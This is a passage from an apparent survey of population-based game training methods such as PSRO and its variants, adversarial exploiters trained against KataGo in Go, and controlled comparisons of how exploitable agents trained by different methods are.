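Like PSRO, AlphaStar's league trains policies against frozen ones, but it chooses opponents using a sampling rule for each role instead of solving a payoff table. Its main agents keep learning throughout the run, whereas PSRO trains each network for one round and then freezes it. The league produces a single network to play with, while PSRO produces a mixture from which the player draws a policy before each game.

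One experiment suggests that a single policy can retain much of a mixture's benefit. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on three maps, then paired each agent with one from a separate but identical run. Agents that had simply learned side by side lost between 34% and 72% of their reward with the unfamiliar partner. Mixtures from a parallel version of PSRO lost between 6% and 15%, and the final policies from those mixtures lost between 12% and 27% when used alone. These figures measure overfitting to a training partner rather than exploitability, because laser tag isn't zero-sum and the unfamiliar agents weren't exploiters.

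### Exploitability can rise along the way

In a large game, researchers stop PSRO when their computing budget runs out, usually long before it reaches an equilibrium. The unfinished mixture can be more exploitable than the starting policy. In the weighted game, always-paper has exploitability 1. If both players start from it, double oracle adds scissors, and the restricted equilibrium becomes always-scissors, with exploitability 2. The payoff table doesn't show this weakness because the population doesn't yet contain rock. According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), exploitability can rise arbitrarily far before the method converges.

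McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, solve this problem by changing the restricted game. Each player still has to mix policies from the population Π, but the opponent may use any policy in the full game. The player's mixture is then

σ* = the mixture σ over Π that minimises max over all π of u(π, σ)

This is the least exploitable mixture that the population allows. The table compares the resulting algorithm, anytime double oracle, with ordinary double oracle on the weighted game. It lists exploitability for populations of one, two and three policies.

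| Starting policy | Double oracle | Anytime double oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1/4, 0 |
| Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 1/2, 0 |
| Scissors | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1/2, 0 |

With rock and paper available, for example, the anytime version plays rock a quarter of the time and paper the rest. Playing some rock makes scissors less profitable for the opponent, even though scissors is not yet in the population.

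Exploitability can't rise from one round to the next under this method. The populations only grow, so every earlier mixture remains available, and the lowest exploitability over a larger set of mixtures can't be higher. McAleer and colleagues also prove that the algorithm ends at an equilibrium after at most as many rounds as there are policies.

The drawback is that finding each mixture requires considering every policy the opponent could use. McAleer and colleagues avoid solving this large game directly by alternating between computing the opponent's best response to the current mixture and shifting weight towards the policies that do better against that response.

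For games that require neural networks, McAleer and colleagues' Anytime PSRO keeps training a single opponent network while the mixture adapts to it. At the end of the round, the opponent network joins its own side's population. The guarantee no longer holds, because a partly trained opponent can fail to exploit a weakness in the mixture, but they report that exploitability tended not to rise in their experiments.

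### Sequential games need too many policies

A PSRO meta-strategy picks one complete policy before the game and follows it to the end. This is inefficient when a game involves many decisions, as McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) show in *XDO* with a small example. Player 1 chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors tables, and both players then make a move at that table. Player 2 needs a plan for each table, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible policies, and ten tables would give 3^10 = 59,049. McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO with exact best responses from 150 random starting populations, and in 122 runs it added all nine of player 2's policies.

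Three policies would have been enough for player 2: rock at both tables, paper at both, and scissors at both. If player 2 chooses among them with equal probability, player 1 can't exploit it at either table. But PSRO adds whichever policy best answers the current mixture, and it can't combine one policy's move at the first table with another's move at the second.

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) allows such combinations. An information state is everything a player knows when making a decision. In XDO's restricted game, a player at any information state may choose any move that some policy in the population makes there. Suppose one of player 2's policies plays rock at the first table and paper at the second, and another plays paper at the first and scissors at the second. PSRO can mix only these two policies, while XDO can use all four combinations of their moves.

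Every XDO round except the last adds a new move at some information state, because a best response that used only the available moves couldn't beat the equilibrium of the restricted game. The number of rounds therefore grows at most linearly with the number of information states. For PSRO, the best upper bound McAleer and colleagues knew of grows exponentially with that number.

Each round of XDO takes more work because the algorithm has to solve a restricted game that is itself sequential. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) shows that the total amount of play can still grow exponentially in the worst case. McAleer and colleagues note that solving the full game directly is faster when an equilibrium needs most of the moves. Their neural version learns which saved policy should choose the move at each decision, but the convergence guarantee may not apply to it.

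### Choosing policies that improve the population

A best response can be new and still add little to the population. Balduzzi and colleagues tried to make populations more varied with a rule called the rectified Nash response. Each policy in the equilibrium mixture gets a successor, which trains only against the opponents that the policy already beats or ties, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, rock's successor would train against scissors and rock but not paper. The population then develops different specialists instead of several versions of the same compromise strategy.

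This rule can miss policies that double oracle would find. Take rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, and add a fourth move that earns 0.4 against each of the other three. If the population contains only rock, paper and scissors, its equilibrium plays them equally often. Against an even mix of rock and scissors, rock earns 0.5 and the fourth move earns 0.4, so rock's successor is rock again. Likewise, paper's successor is paper and scissors' successor is scissors. The fourth move never enters the population, although it beats every move there. Double oracle would add it in the next round, because it is the best response to the whole mixture.

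A more common approach adds a reward for playing differently, so that the new policy π maximises

u(π, σ) + λ · D(π, Π)

Here D measures how much π differs from the policies in the population Π, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, PSD-PSRO, which compares the probabilities that policies give to their moves. But an unusual policy isn't necessarily useful, since bad moves can also make it different.

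Zhang and colleagues instead choose policies by how much they improve the population. They measure this by population exploitability, the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of the population's policies. Anytime PSRO searches for this mixture but always adds a response to it, without checking whether another policy would improve the population more.

They also prove that for any rule that chooses the meta-strategy only from the payoff table, and for any number N, there is a game with N policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N policies first. The proof constructs the payoffs of the undiscovered policies so that each best response helps as little as possible. In some of these games, the equilibrium needs only one policy, and a rule with access to the full game would reach it in three rounds. These are worst cases built for each rule, so they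 don't show how often ordinary games behave this way.

Each round of their method, Global PSRO, has four steps:

1. Create several mixtures over the current population, one with an ordinary meta-strategy solver and the rest at random.
2. Train a response to each mixture. A single network learns all of them, with the mixture as an extra input.
3. Estimate how exploitable the population would be after adding each response, using the Anytime PSRO procedure of training an opponent while the mixture adapts to it.
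4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent trained to produce that estimate.

The estimates contain errors, and a population may appear to improve even though its best mixture hardly uses the new policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore raise the estimate for responses with little weight in the mixture.

They compared methods on several card and dice games. The largest was a 13-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid for prizes with their cards. The table shows estimated population exploitability after different amounts of training.

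| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSD-PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| PSRO, uniform mixture | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSD-PSRO, uniform mixture | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

The diversity reward didn't help with the equilibrium mixture, and with the uniform mixture it helped only late in training. Anytime PSRO did much better than ordinary PSRO at first, but its lead disappeared by the end.

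Zhang and colleagues couldn't compute exact values for this game, so the figures depend on how well they trained the test opponents. Between 76.8 and 96 million steps, Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084. The true value can't rise as a population grows, so the estimates must have errors of roughly this size. Global PSRO's final lead is about three times as large as this error. When Zhang and colleagues picked one of the candidate responses at random instead, results were much worse, which suggests that the selection step accounts for much of the gain. The method had no advantage in three-card Kuhn poker.

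### Approximate best responses

The proof that double oracle ends at an equilibrium requires exact best responses. When a learned response fails to beat the current mixture, the mixture may already be an equilibrium, or training may have gone badly, as it did for the exploiters that never beat the stronger chess agents. If the response were known to earn within ε of the best possible result, the proof would still show that neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies, but nobody knows ε for a neural network in a large game.

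The payoff table is also approximate. After 1,000 games between two equally strong policies, the estimated win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A PSRO run that stops finding improvements therefore shows only that the learner found nothing better with its training budget.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each policy as a program. The model receives the game's rules and either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a summary of what they do, and has to write a program that beats them. The simplest variant accepts the first attempt. Another tests the program and, if it loses, has the model revise it up to ten times. A third uses AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly modifies programs and favours those with the best results.

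The researchers tested these variants on 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player can try to detect patterns in the opponent's moves. After 20 PSRO iterations, they played the final mixtures against 43 programs that people had written for competitions or as simple test opponents.

| Method | Average score per match | Average loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, first attempt | 130 | 67 |
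| Programs, with revisions | 160 | 38 |
| Programs, with AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −109 | 423 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 165 | 16 |

The programs did far better than the neural networks that PSRO trained. Contextual regret minimisation, a self-play algorithm from an earlier study, did even better on both measures. In the last column, the difference between AlphaEvolve and the variant with revisions is within the variation between runs.

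Choosing every move at random would score about zero against each opponent, so all these methods accept some risk to exploit patterns. The last column is only a weak test of exploitability, because none of the 43 opponents was designed to beat these programs. Writing policies as code lets a researcher read a policy to find out why it loses.

### Learning while the population grows

Double oracle solves a new restricted game every time it adds a policy. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) instead treats the whole run as one long learning process. Each player gives each of its policies a weight and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the player multiplies the weight of policy s by exp(η · u), where u is what s would have earned in that round and η is the learning rate. The player also regularly computes a best response to the opponent's past play. If that response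 is new, the player adds it and resets all the weights to equal values.

As the first section explained, the exploitability of the players' average policies depends on their regret. Between two resets, a player with K policies accumulates regret of at most about √(n ln K) over n rounds. There are around k resets in T rounds, where k is the final size of the larger population, so a player's total regret is at most about √(T k ln k). Dividing by T gives an exploitability of order √(k ln k / T).

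Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki point out that each reset throws away what the player has learned. Their method, Virtual Double Oracle, keeps the old weights and gives a new policy the weight it would have built up if it had been available from the start. This doesn't require replaying old games. A policy's total payoff over the past τ rounds equals τ times its payoff against the opponent's average mixture over those rounds, so its weight is

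w(s) = exp(η · τ · u(s, average opponent))

Suppose a player in the weighted game has rock and paper, η is 0.1, and the opponent has played rock 5 times and paper 15 times. Over these 20 rounds, rock would have earned −15 and paper 5. The player now discovers scissors, which would have earned 15 − 2 × 5 = 5. The weights are exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 for rock and exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 for each of the others, so the player uses rock 6% of the time and paper and scissors 47% each. After a reset, the player would have used rock a third of the time, despite its poor record.

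A new policy that immediately takes most of the play can increase regret, because the player couldn't use it in earlier rounds. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki assign each new policy a penalty of −ln(1 − q), where q is its share of the play on arrival. The penalty is about 0.63 for scissors in the example. They prove that exploitability falls at the faster rate √(k / T) if the sum of these penalties grows at most in proportion to k. This condition holds if, for example, no new policy takes more than 90% of the play on arrival, since each penalty is then at most 2.3. Their measurements support the condition, but they don't prove it for every game.

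The gain over Online Double Oracle is a factor of √(ln k). In the Leduc poker runs, k was about 130, so the factor would be about 2.2 if the two bounds had equal constants.

The faster rate also applies only to opponents who use policies that the method has already discovered. The exploitability in the full game is

full exploitability = exploitability by discovered policies + discovery gap

where the discovery gap is the extra amount that opponents could gain with other policies. If both players have only rock and paper, for example, their average play approaches always-paper. Neither rock nor paper can exploit this, so the first term falls to zero, but an opponent who plays scissors still wins 1 per game. In such a small game, the next best-response check would find scissors. The theorem doesn't limit how many checks a larger game might need, and k could grow to include every policy in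 the game.

*Online Double Oracle* claims that k depends only on how many policies the equilibrium uses. This claim calls for caution, because Zhang and colleagues constructed games in which PSRO had to add every policy even when the equilibrium used only one. Their theorem doesn't settle the question, however, because it covers rules that use only the current payoff table, and Online Double Oracle also uses past play.

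Poor best responses cause a further problem for Virtual Double Oracle. With exact best responses in Leduc poker, it ended with lower exploitability than the version that resets the weights. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki then made the responses worse, either by replacing 10% of their moves with random ones or by computing them against only ten sampled opponents. In both cases, Virtual Double Oracle did worse than the resetting version in Leduc poker and four-card Goofspiel, probably because it gave too much weight to early, flawed policies.

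Dividing the exponent in the weight formula by 50 makes the weights more equal, and this version did better than resetting in both games. But the researchers chose the divisor after seeing the results, and the best value differed between games, so a developer would have to find it by experiment.

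## Repeated attack and defence in Go

Leagues and PSRO train many policies, but a simpler procedure needs only two learners. An exploiter trains against the target, the target trains until it beats that exploiter, and then the target is frozen and attacked again. The best evidence on whether this can make a superhuman program secure comes from Go, where Tseng and colleagues trained new exploiters against repaired versions of KataGo.

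"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" presents Go as an easy case for making an AI robust. KataGo already plays far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in a zero-sum game a program need not play worse to become harder to exploit. The known weakness is also easy to describe. KataGo misjudges a large group of its own stones when the group forms a ring around a small enemy group, and an experienced player can easily teach a novice how to avoid losing the ring.

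### Training from hand-written positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began the first defence in December 2022. Ordinary self-play rarely produces rings, so he wrote positions containing them, based on the exploiter's strategy, and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from these positions. KataGo plays both sides, and its network learns from the result which side was really winning. As online players found other kinds of ring, Wu added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

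This fixed the known attack, though the original exploiter's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that exploiter even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the exploiter against the May 2023 network, and the exploiter began to win again. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much training on ring positions. The last column of the table gives each exploiter's training compute as a share of KataGo's.

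| KataGo network | Type of attack | KataGo's visits | Exploiter's win rate | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack uses the superko rule instead of a ring. This rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the exploiter capture two, a move that would be pointless even without superko. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids it, and one of the exploiter's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids.

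This exploiter started from an early version of the original exploiter, saved before it had discovered rings. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more, but 512 visits is well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network is already superhuman. When they told Wu about the attack, he found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the training on rings probably hadn't caused the weakness.

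In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the gift exploiter's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the ring exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. This second patch worked faster than the first.

Tseng and colleagues then took the exploiter that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network and trained it further against the patched one. It learned to make KataGo build a larger, oblong ring. The 9% in the table includes all of the exploiter's earlier training. The new training took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the 41,511 that KataGo's own training had taken by then. The exploiter was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped because of the cost, so its results probably understate the weakness.

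The larger ring also worked against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the exploiter trained against that network. So the weakness existed before the February patch, and the earlier attack had missed it.

The patches still made KataGo harder to exploit. The original exploiter won 72% of games against the unpatched program even when the program used 10 million visits, while the highest win rate against a patched network using 65,536 visits was 56%. The ring exploiter trained against the December network also formed almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer variants of the attack still worked.

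### Nine rounds of training

Hand-written positions require someone to notice a weakness and write examples of it. Tseng and colleagues' second defence, iterated adversarial training, replaces this work with games against the exploiter. They started from the June 2022 KataGo network, which had no training on rings, and the original exploiter. Each round had two steps:

1. Continue training the target. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the exploiter stops rising.
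2. Freeze the target and continue training the exploiter against it, gradually increasing the target's visits. Stop when the exploiter wins most games at a chosen number of visits or the computing budget runs out.

The self-play games preserve the target's ordinary Go skill. In preliminary tests, the target often became weaker when self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data, and it learned to beat the exploiter more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more. Tseng and colleagues settled on 90%. A self-play game provides twice as much data about moves as a game against the exploiter, because the target learns only from its own moves. Self-play in 82% of games therefore supplies

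(82 × 2) / (82 × 2 + 18) ≈ 90%

of this data. The target used 300 visits per move in training and the exploiter used 600, which made their computing costs similar because about half of the exploiter's visits ran the target's network.

The target also needed to keep its defences against earlier exploiters. It never played them again, but its store of recent training games was large enough to hold the games from every previous round. These games played the same role as the pools of saved opponents described earlier, although Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this. The exploiter's store was smaller, and each round's games replaced those from the round before.

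The table shows how much computation each round took and the highest number of target visits in the exploiter's training.

| Round | Training the target, GPU-days | Training the exploiter, GPU-days | Target's highest visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
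| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

At 256 visits, the target soon won more than 95% of its games against each new exploiter, and it kept beating those from all earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that played very poor Go. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 GPU-days of training did not remove the remaining losses. With very little search, the target stayed vulnerable in every round.

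In rounds 5 to 8, the exploiters never trained against a target using more than 64 visits. Those from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly when the target used 16 or more, but the target used 300 when it trained against them. It therefore won most of those games without having to learn much. Tseng and colleagues say it isn't clear that training against such weak exploiters helps, so probably not all nine rounds were useful.

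### New attacks on the defended program

The ninth-round exploiter trained against the finished target, which had no further round of defence. It won 59% of its games when the target used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the exploiter had never trained against more than 512. The target had learned to beat nine successive exploiters, including the original, but was still vulnerable to the next.

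This exploiter had inherited eight rounds of training against earlier versions of the target, an advantage that an outside attacker wouldn't have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more exploiters without access to those versions. One started from the early version of the original exploiter that the gift attack had also started from, and the other from the finished version.

| Exploiter | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Share of the target's compute |
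|---|---|---|---|
| From the early version | 81% | 4% | 5% |
| From the finished original | 91% | 5% | 9% |

The first of these exploiters learned to attack rings on its own. It gets KataGo to build a ring out of bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones separated by a gap one point wide. A bamboo joint is normally secure, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the player can connect at the other. Late in the game, the exploiter threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, which fills the ring's last open point, and the exploiter captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the exploiter had left exposed.

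After about 500 GPU-days, the exploiter was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, which was less computation than the original exploiter had needed to beat the undefended program. The second exploiter needed only 211 GPU-days beyond the training it inherited. It opens strangely, passing on its first few moves.

Both exploiters used 600 visits, slightly more than the target's 512, so they might have won only because they searched more. To check this, Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of these two exploiters and the gift exploiter. At 64 visits, the three still won between 55% and 91% of their games. Without search, they won between 13% and 29%, far more than players this weak would normally win against KataGo.

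The low win rates at 4,096 visits may mean that the defence works when the program searches enough, or that the two exploiters needed more training. Both had stopped improving, but the original exploiter also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against much more search. The ninth-round exploiter shows that the defended program has weaknesses at high visit counts. An attacker without that exploiter's training history would have to find them some other way, and nobody knows how much computation that would take.

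The compute shares depend on what counts as the target's training. Tseng and colleagues' total of 28,296 GPU-days for the defended program includes the exploiters it trained against. The program's own training took about 21,960 GPU-days. Measured against that smaller figure, the share rises from 5% to 6.4% for the exploiter that started from the early version, and from 26% to 33% for the ninth-round exploiter. On either count, each of these attacks took at most about a third of the computation used to train the program.

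### The price of the defence

Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 18 times as much computation as training the target. In the fourth round, Tseng and colleagues used 420 GPU-days training exploiters against an intermediate version of the target. They later thought they could have skipped this training, which would have lowered the ratio to about 17.

They nevertheless conclude that attackers have the advantage, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to deal with all of them. The defender also has to train both the exploiter and the target, since it can't train against an exploit until it has found one. Training the target takes little compute once an exploiter exists, so the search for new exploits limits how many rounds a developer can run.

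The defence also made the program worse at ordinary Go. The undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended version when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate the difference at 107 Elo points. The defended program is still superhuman, with an estimated rating of 5,017, compared with 3,877 for the highest-rated human in history.

The games against exploiters may not account for the whole loss of strength. To simplify the experiment, Tseng and colleagues turned off several features of KataGo's normal self-play, such as handicap games and variation in the rules, and any of these changes could have affected its strength. KataGo's own training on hand-written positions used a much smaller share of games, and its networks kept getting stronger.

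### Why the fixes don't carry over

The exploiters in the nine-round series all used rings, but the details changed. One built a very large group inside the ring, and others built a small one. In rounds 7 and 8, the inner group contained kos, where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The last exploiter settled on a compact diamond shape. A person who understands one of these attacks can defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

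In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu suggests that KataGo's network has learned shortcuts that work for ordinary groups but fail for ring-shaped ones. Whether a group lives often depends on its eyes, which are enclosed empty points that the opponent can't safely fill. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real from the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is normally false and gives no lasting protection. But when a group loops back on itself, in a rare shape called a two-headed dragon, two eyes that look false by this test can both be real.

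Wu says people usually understand the exception after a few examples, while a network needs many examples that cover different combinations of features. The outcome of a fight between groups can depend on the size of their eyes, how many open points they have, whether they share any of those points, and whether there is a ko. Even a large set of training positions will leave out some combinations. He adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

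One possible cause was the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information mainly from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that it might therefore learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Training it entirely on its own games took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of top professionals.

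The original exploiter won 2.5% of its games against this transformer program at 512 visits without new training. After another 409 GPU-days of training against it, the exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness had appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program improved. The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network, although a much deeper transformer or a different design might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause.

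A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better against the original attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained this mixed network and a purely convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. These games came from an existing exploiter, so the result doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an exploiter trained to beat it. KataGo's patched networks also did well against the original exploiter and then lost to new ones.

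### Defences that nobody has tried in Go

Tseng and colleagues trained only one exploiter per round, starting each from the previous one. AlphaStar's league trained several at a time and often reset them. The lack of resets in the Go experiment may be one reason its exploiters all relied on rings.

The attack that started from the early version took 1,237 GPU-days of new training, so resetting the exploiter for all nine attacks would have taken about 11,100, more than twice what the series used. Resetting might not have produced much variety either. The same starting point led to the gift attack against KataGo's December 2023 network, but to another ring attack against the defended program.

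Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover weaknesses like the ring and remove them during training, but they didn't test it. One difficulty is that a population offers protection only if its members have different weaknesses. In their experiments, the ninth-round exploiter beats every earlier version of the target, even when those versions search heavily, so choosing one of them at random before each game would not have stopped it.

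They also suggest DeepNash, which trains towards an approximate Nash equilibrium and is the method behind DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego. Another option is to keep updating the Go program while an attacker is learning to beat it. This would remove the attacker's main advantage, which is that its target never changes.

Developers could also use attacks that take less compute, so that the target can train against many more of them. In latent adversarial training, for example, the attacker disturbs the network's internal signals directly instead of learning to reach a bad position through legal moves. Tseng and colleagues are moderately hopeful about training against a larger collection of attacks, because the target learned to beat each exploiter so easily, but the experiment doesn't show how many attacks would be enough.

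### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the "vast majority" of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He credits the positions that he and others added by hand, but says the problem is "still unsolved" as a research question because some unusual rings will still defeat the network. This agrees with the results from 2024. An exploiter looks for positions beyond the already known ones that Wu's "vast majority" describes.

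KataGo has also changed since Tseng and colleagues tested it. In May 2024, the project began releasing larger convolutional networks, which Tseng's team didn't attack because their modified software couldn't run them. In summer 2026, it released transformer-based networks. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses KataGo, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

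No published study appears to have trained an exploiter against either generation. Better reading of complicated fights might help against rings, but the vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design has removed the weakness. The vision transformer's 78% loss rate can't be used as an estimate for the new KataGo networks, which are much stronger and come from a project that trains on ring positions.

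A human victory over KataGo in July 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had studied KataGo for months, and many experts had thought he would do well to win one game. In the deciding game, he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

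Shin said afterwards that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which helps an opponent who starts with a lead. He also said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with the same handicap. The match shows that the gap between KataGo and the best human was smaller than many had thought, but an amateur using the ring attack had beaten an earlier KataGo without any handicap.

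## Controlled comparisons of exploitability

The Go experiments show that new exploiters can beat a patched program, but they don't show whether a league or PSRO would have left fewer weaknesses than plain self-play. Answering that requires a controlled comparison, in which researchers train agents for one game with several methods, freeze them, and attack each in the same way. If the game is small enough, they can calculate each agent's exploitability exactly instead.

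### Five training methods in Street Fighter

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*. Both players used the same character, and the agents saw only the screen. Every method started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent and used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

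Independent learning, the simplest method, trains one agent for each side of the screen against the current version of the other. The two-timescale method does the same but lets one side learn faster. The other three methods are fictitious self-play, PSRO and a small league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side.

Li and colleagues then froze the agents with the highest Elo ratings and trained new PPO exploiters against them until the exploiters stopped improving. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the agent on the left of the screen and the second is for the agent on the right.

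| Method | Training steps, millions | Elo | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Starting policy | | | 99% / 99% |

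Both players have the same character, so an agent without weaknesses would lose about half its games to the best possible exploiter. This makes 50% the ideal figure in the last column, and no method came close. The league used about 14 times as many training steps as independent learning. Its left-hand agent gained 600 Elo points from this, but a new exploiter still won 94% of games against it, compared with 96% against the independent learner. The league's right-hand agent was slightly easier to exploit than the independent learner. Win rates varied by as much as 5 percentage points across three repetitions, so most of the differences are too small to rank the methods.

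This was hard to predict from results inside the league. At one stage of training, the left-hand main agent had a high win rate against every right-hand player in the league except the current main agent, so it was beating the exploiters too. People also found that they could beat the finished agents fairly consistently by combining a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks.

Li and colleagues attacked single agents, but the convergence guarantees of PSRO and fictitious self-play cover a mixture of policies, so the test was harder on those two methods than on the league. PSRO's mixture in *Street Fighter* may have been less exploitable than its best member. This caveat doesn't apply to the league, because players use its main agent on its own.

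Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, includes the FightLadder study as a chapter, so the two don't count as separate evidence.

### How long a new exploiter needs

When almost every exploiter ends up winning, final win rates are a poor measure of how hard each weakness was to find. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) therefore measured how long new exploiters had to train before they outperformed their targets.

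Their method trains one main agent against n opponents. The opponents learn to beat a frozen copy of the main agent, then the main agent learns against frozen copies of all the opponents, and the two phases alternate. The opponents have the same network design and goal, and differ only in their random starting weights. In AlphaStar's terms, they are n main exploiters that never reset. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the main agent, so the population needs n + 1 times as many steps as the main agent alone.

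One of their test games was a version of laser tag in which a player who gets hit loses a point, which makes the game zero-sum. They trained five main agents with each method for 25 million steps, then attacked each agent with three new exploiters trained for up to 50 million steps.

The exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps, or less than 60% of the target's own training, to raise their average score above zero against agents trained by self-play. This took almost twice as long against agents trained with 80 opponents. Populations of 20, 40 and 60 also helped. Larger populations generally helped more, though the gains shrank and the results were noisy.

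The defence multiplied the defender's training steps by 81 but only about doubled the number the attacker needed. With 80 opponents, training took 81 × 25 million = 2,025 million steps, while an attack needed fewer than 30 million, under 1.5% of that total.

With longer training, the exploiters eventually outperformed the population-trained agents on average, but their average score against the self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against the self-play agents was less stable. An attacker can keep the best version of the exploiter, so the later decline doesn't make the self-play agents safe. Population training gave more consistent results than self-play, which produced some agents that were hard to exploit from the start and others that were easy.

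Population training did much better in Simple Push, a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Only the defender knows which one it is. The aggressor tries to stay near the target and keep the defender away from it. In the original game, new exploiters did not outperform the ordinary self-play opponents.

Czempin and Gleave then added a channel that let each player send one of 50 symbols to its opponent. The symbols had no effect on the game, so an ideal player would ignore them. With this channel, exploiters playing defender scored almost twice as much against self-play aggressors as ordinary defenders did.

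Training the aggressor against just two opponents removed most of this advantage. Exploiters had to train for at least as long as their target before they outperformed ordinary defenders, and even when they trained twice as long, their attack was fairly weak. Populations of 4, 8 or 16 gave no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push has only a few.

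In both games, the researchers trained the self-play agents for as many steps as the main agent, rather than as many as the whole population combined. They argue that extra self-play rarely helps once an agent has stopped improving. If that is right, developers can at least put spare computation to good use by training a population.

### Approaching equilibrium without a population

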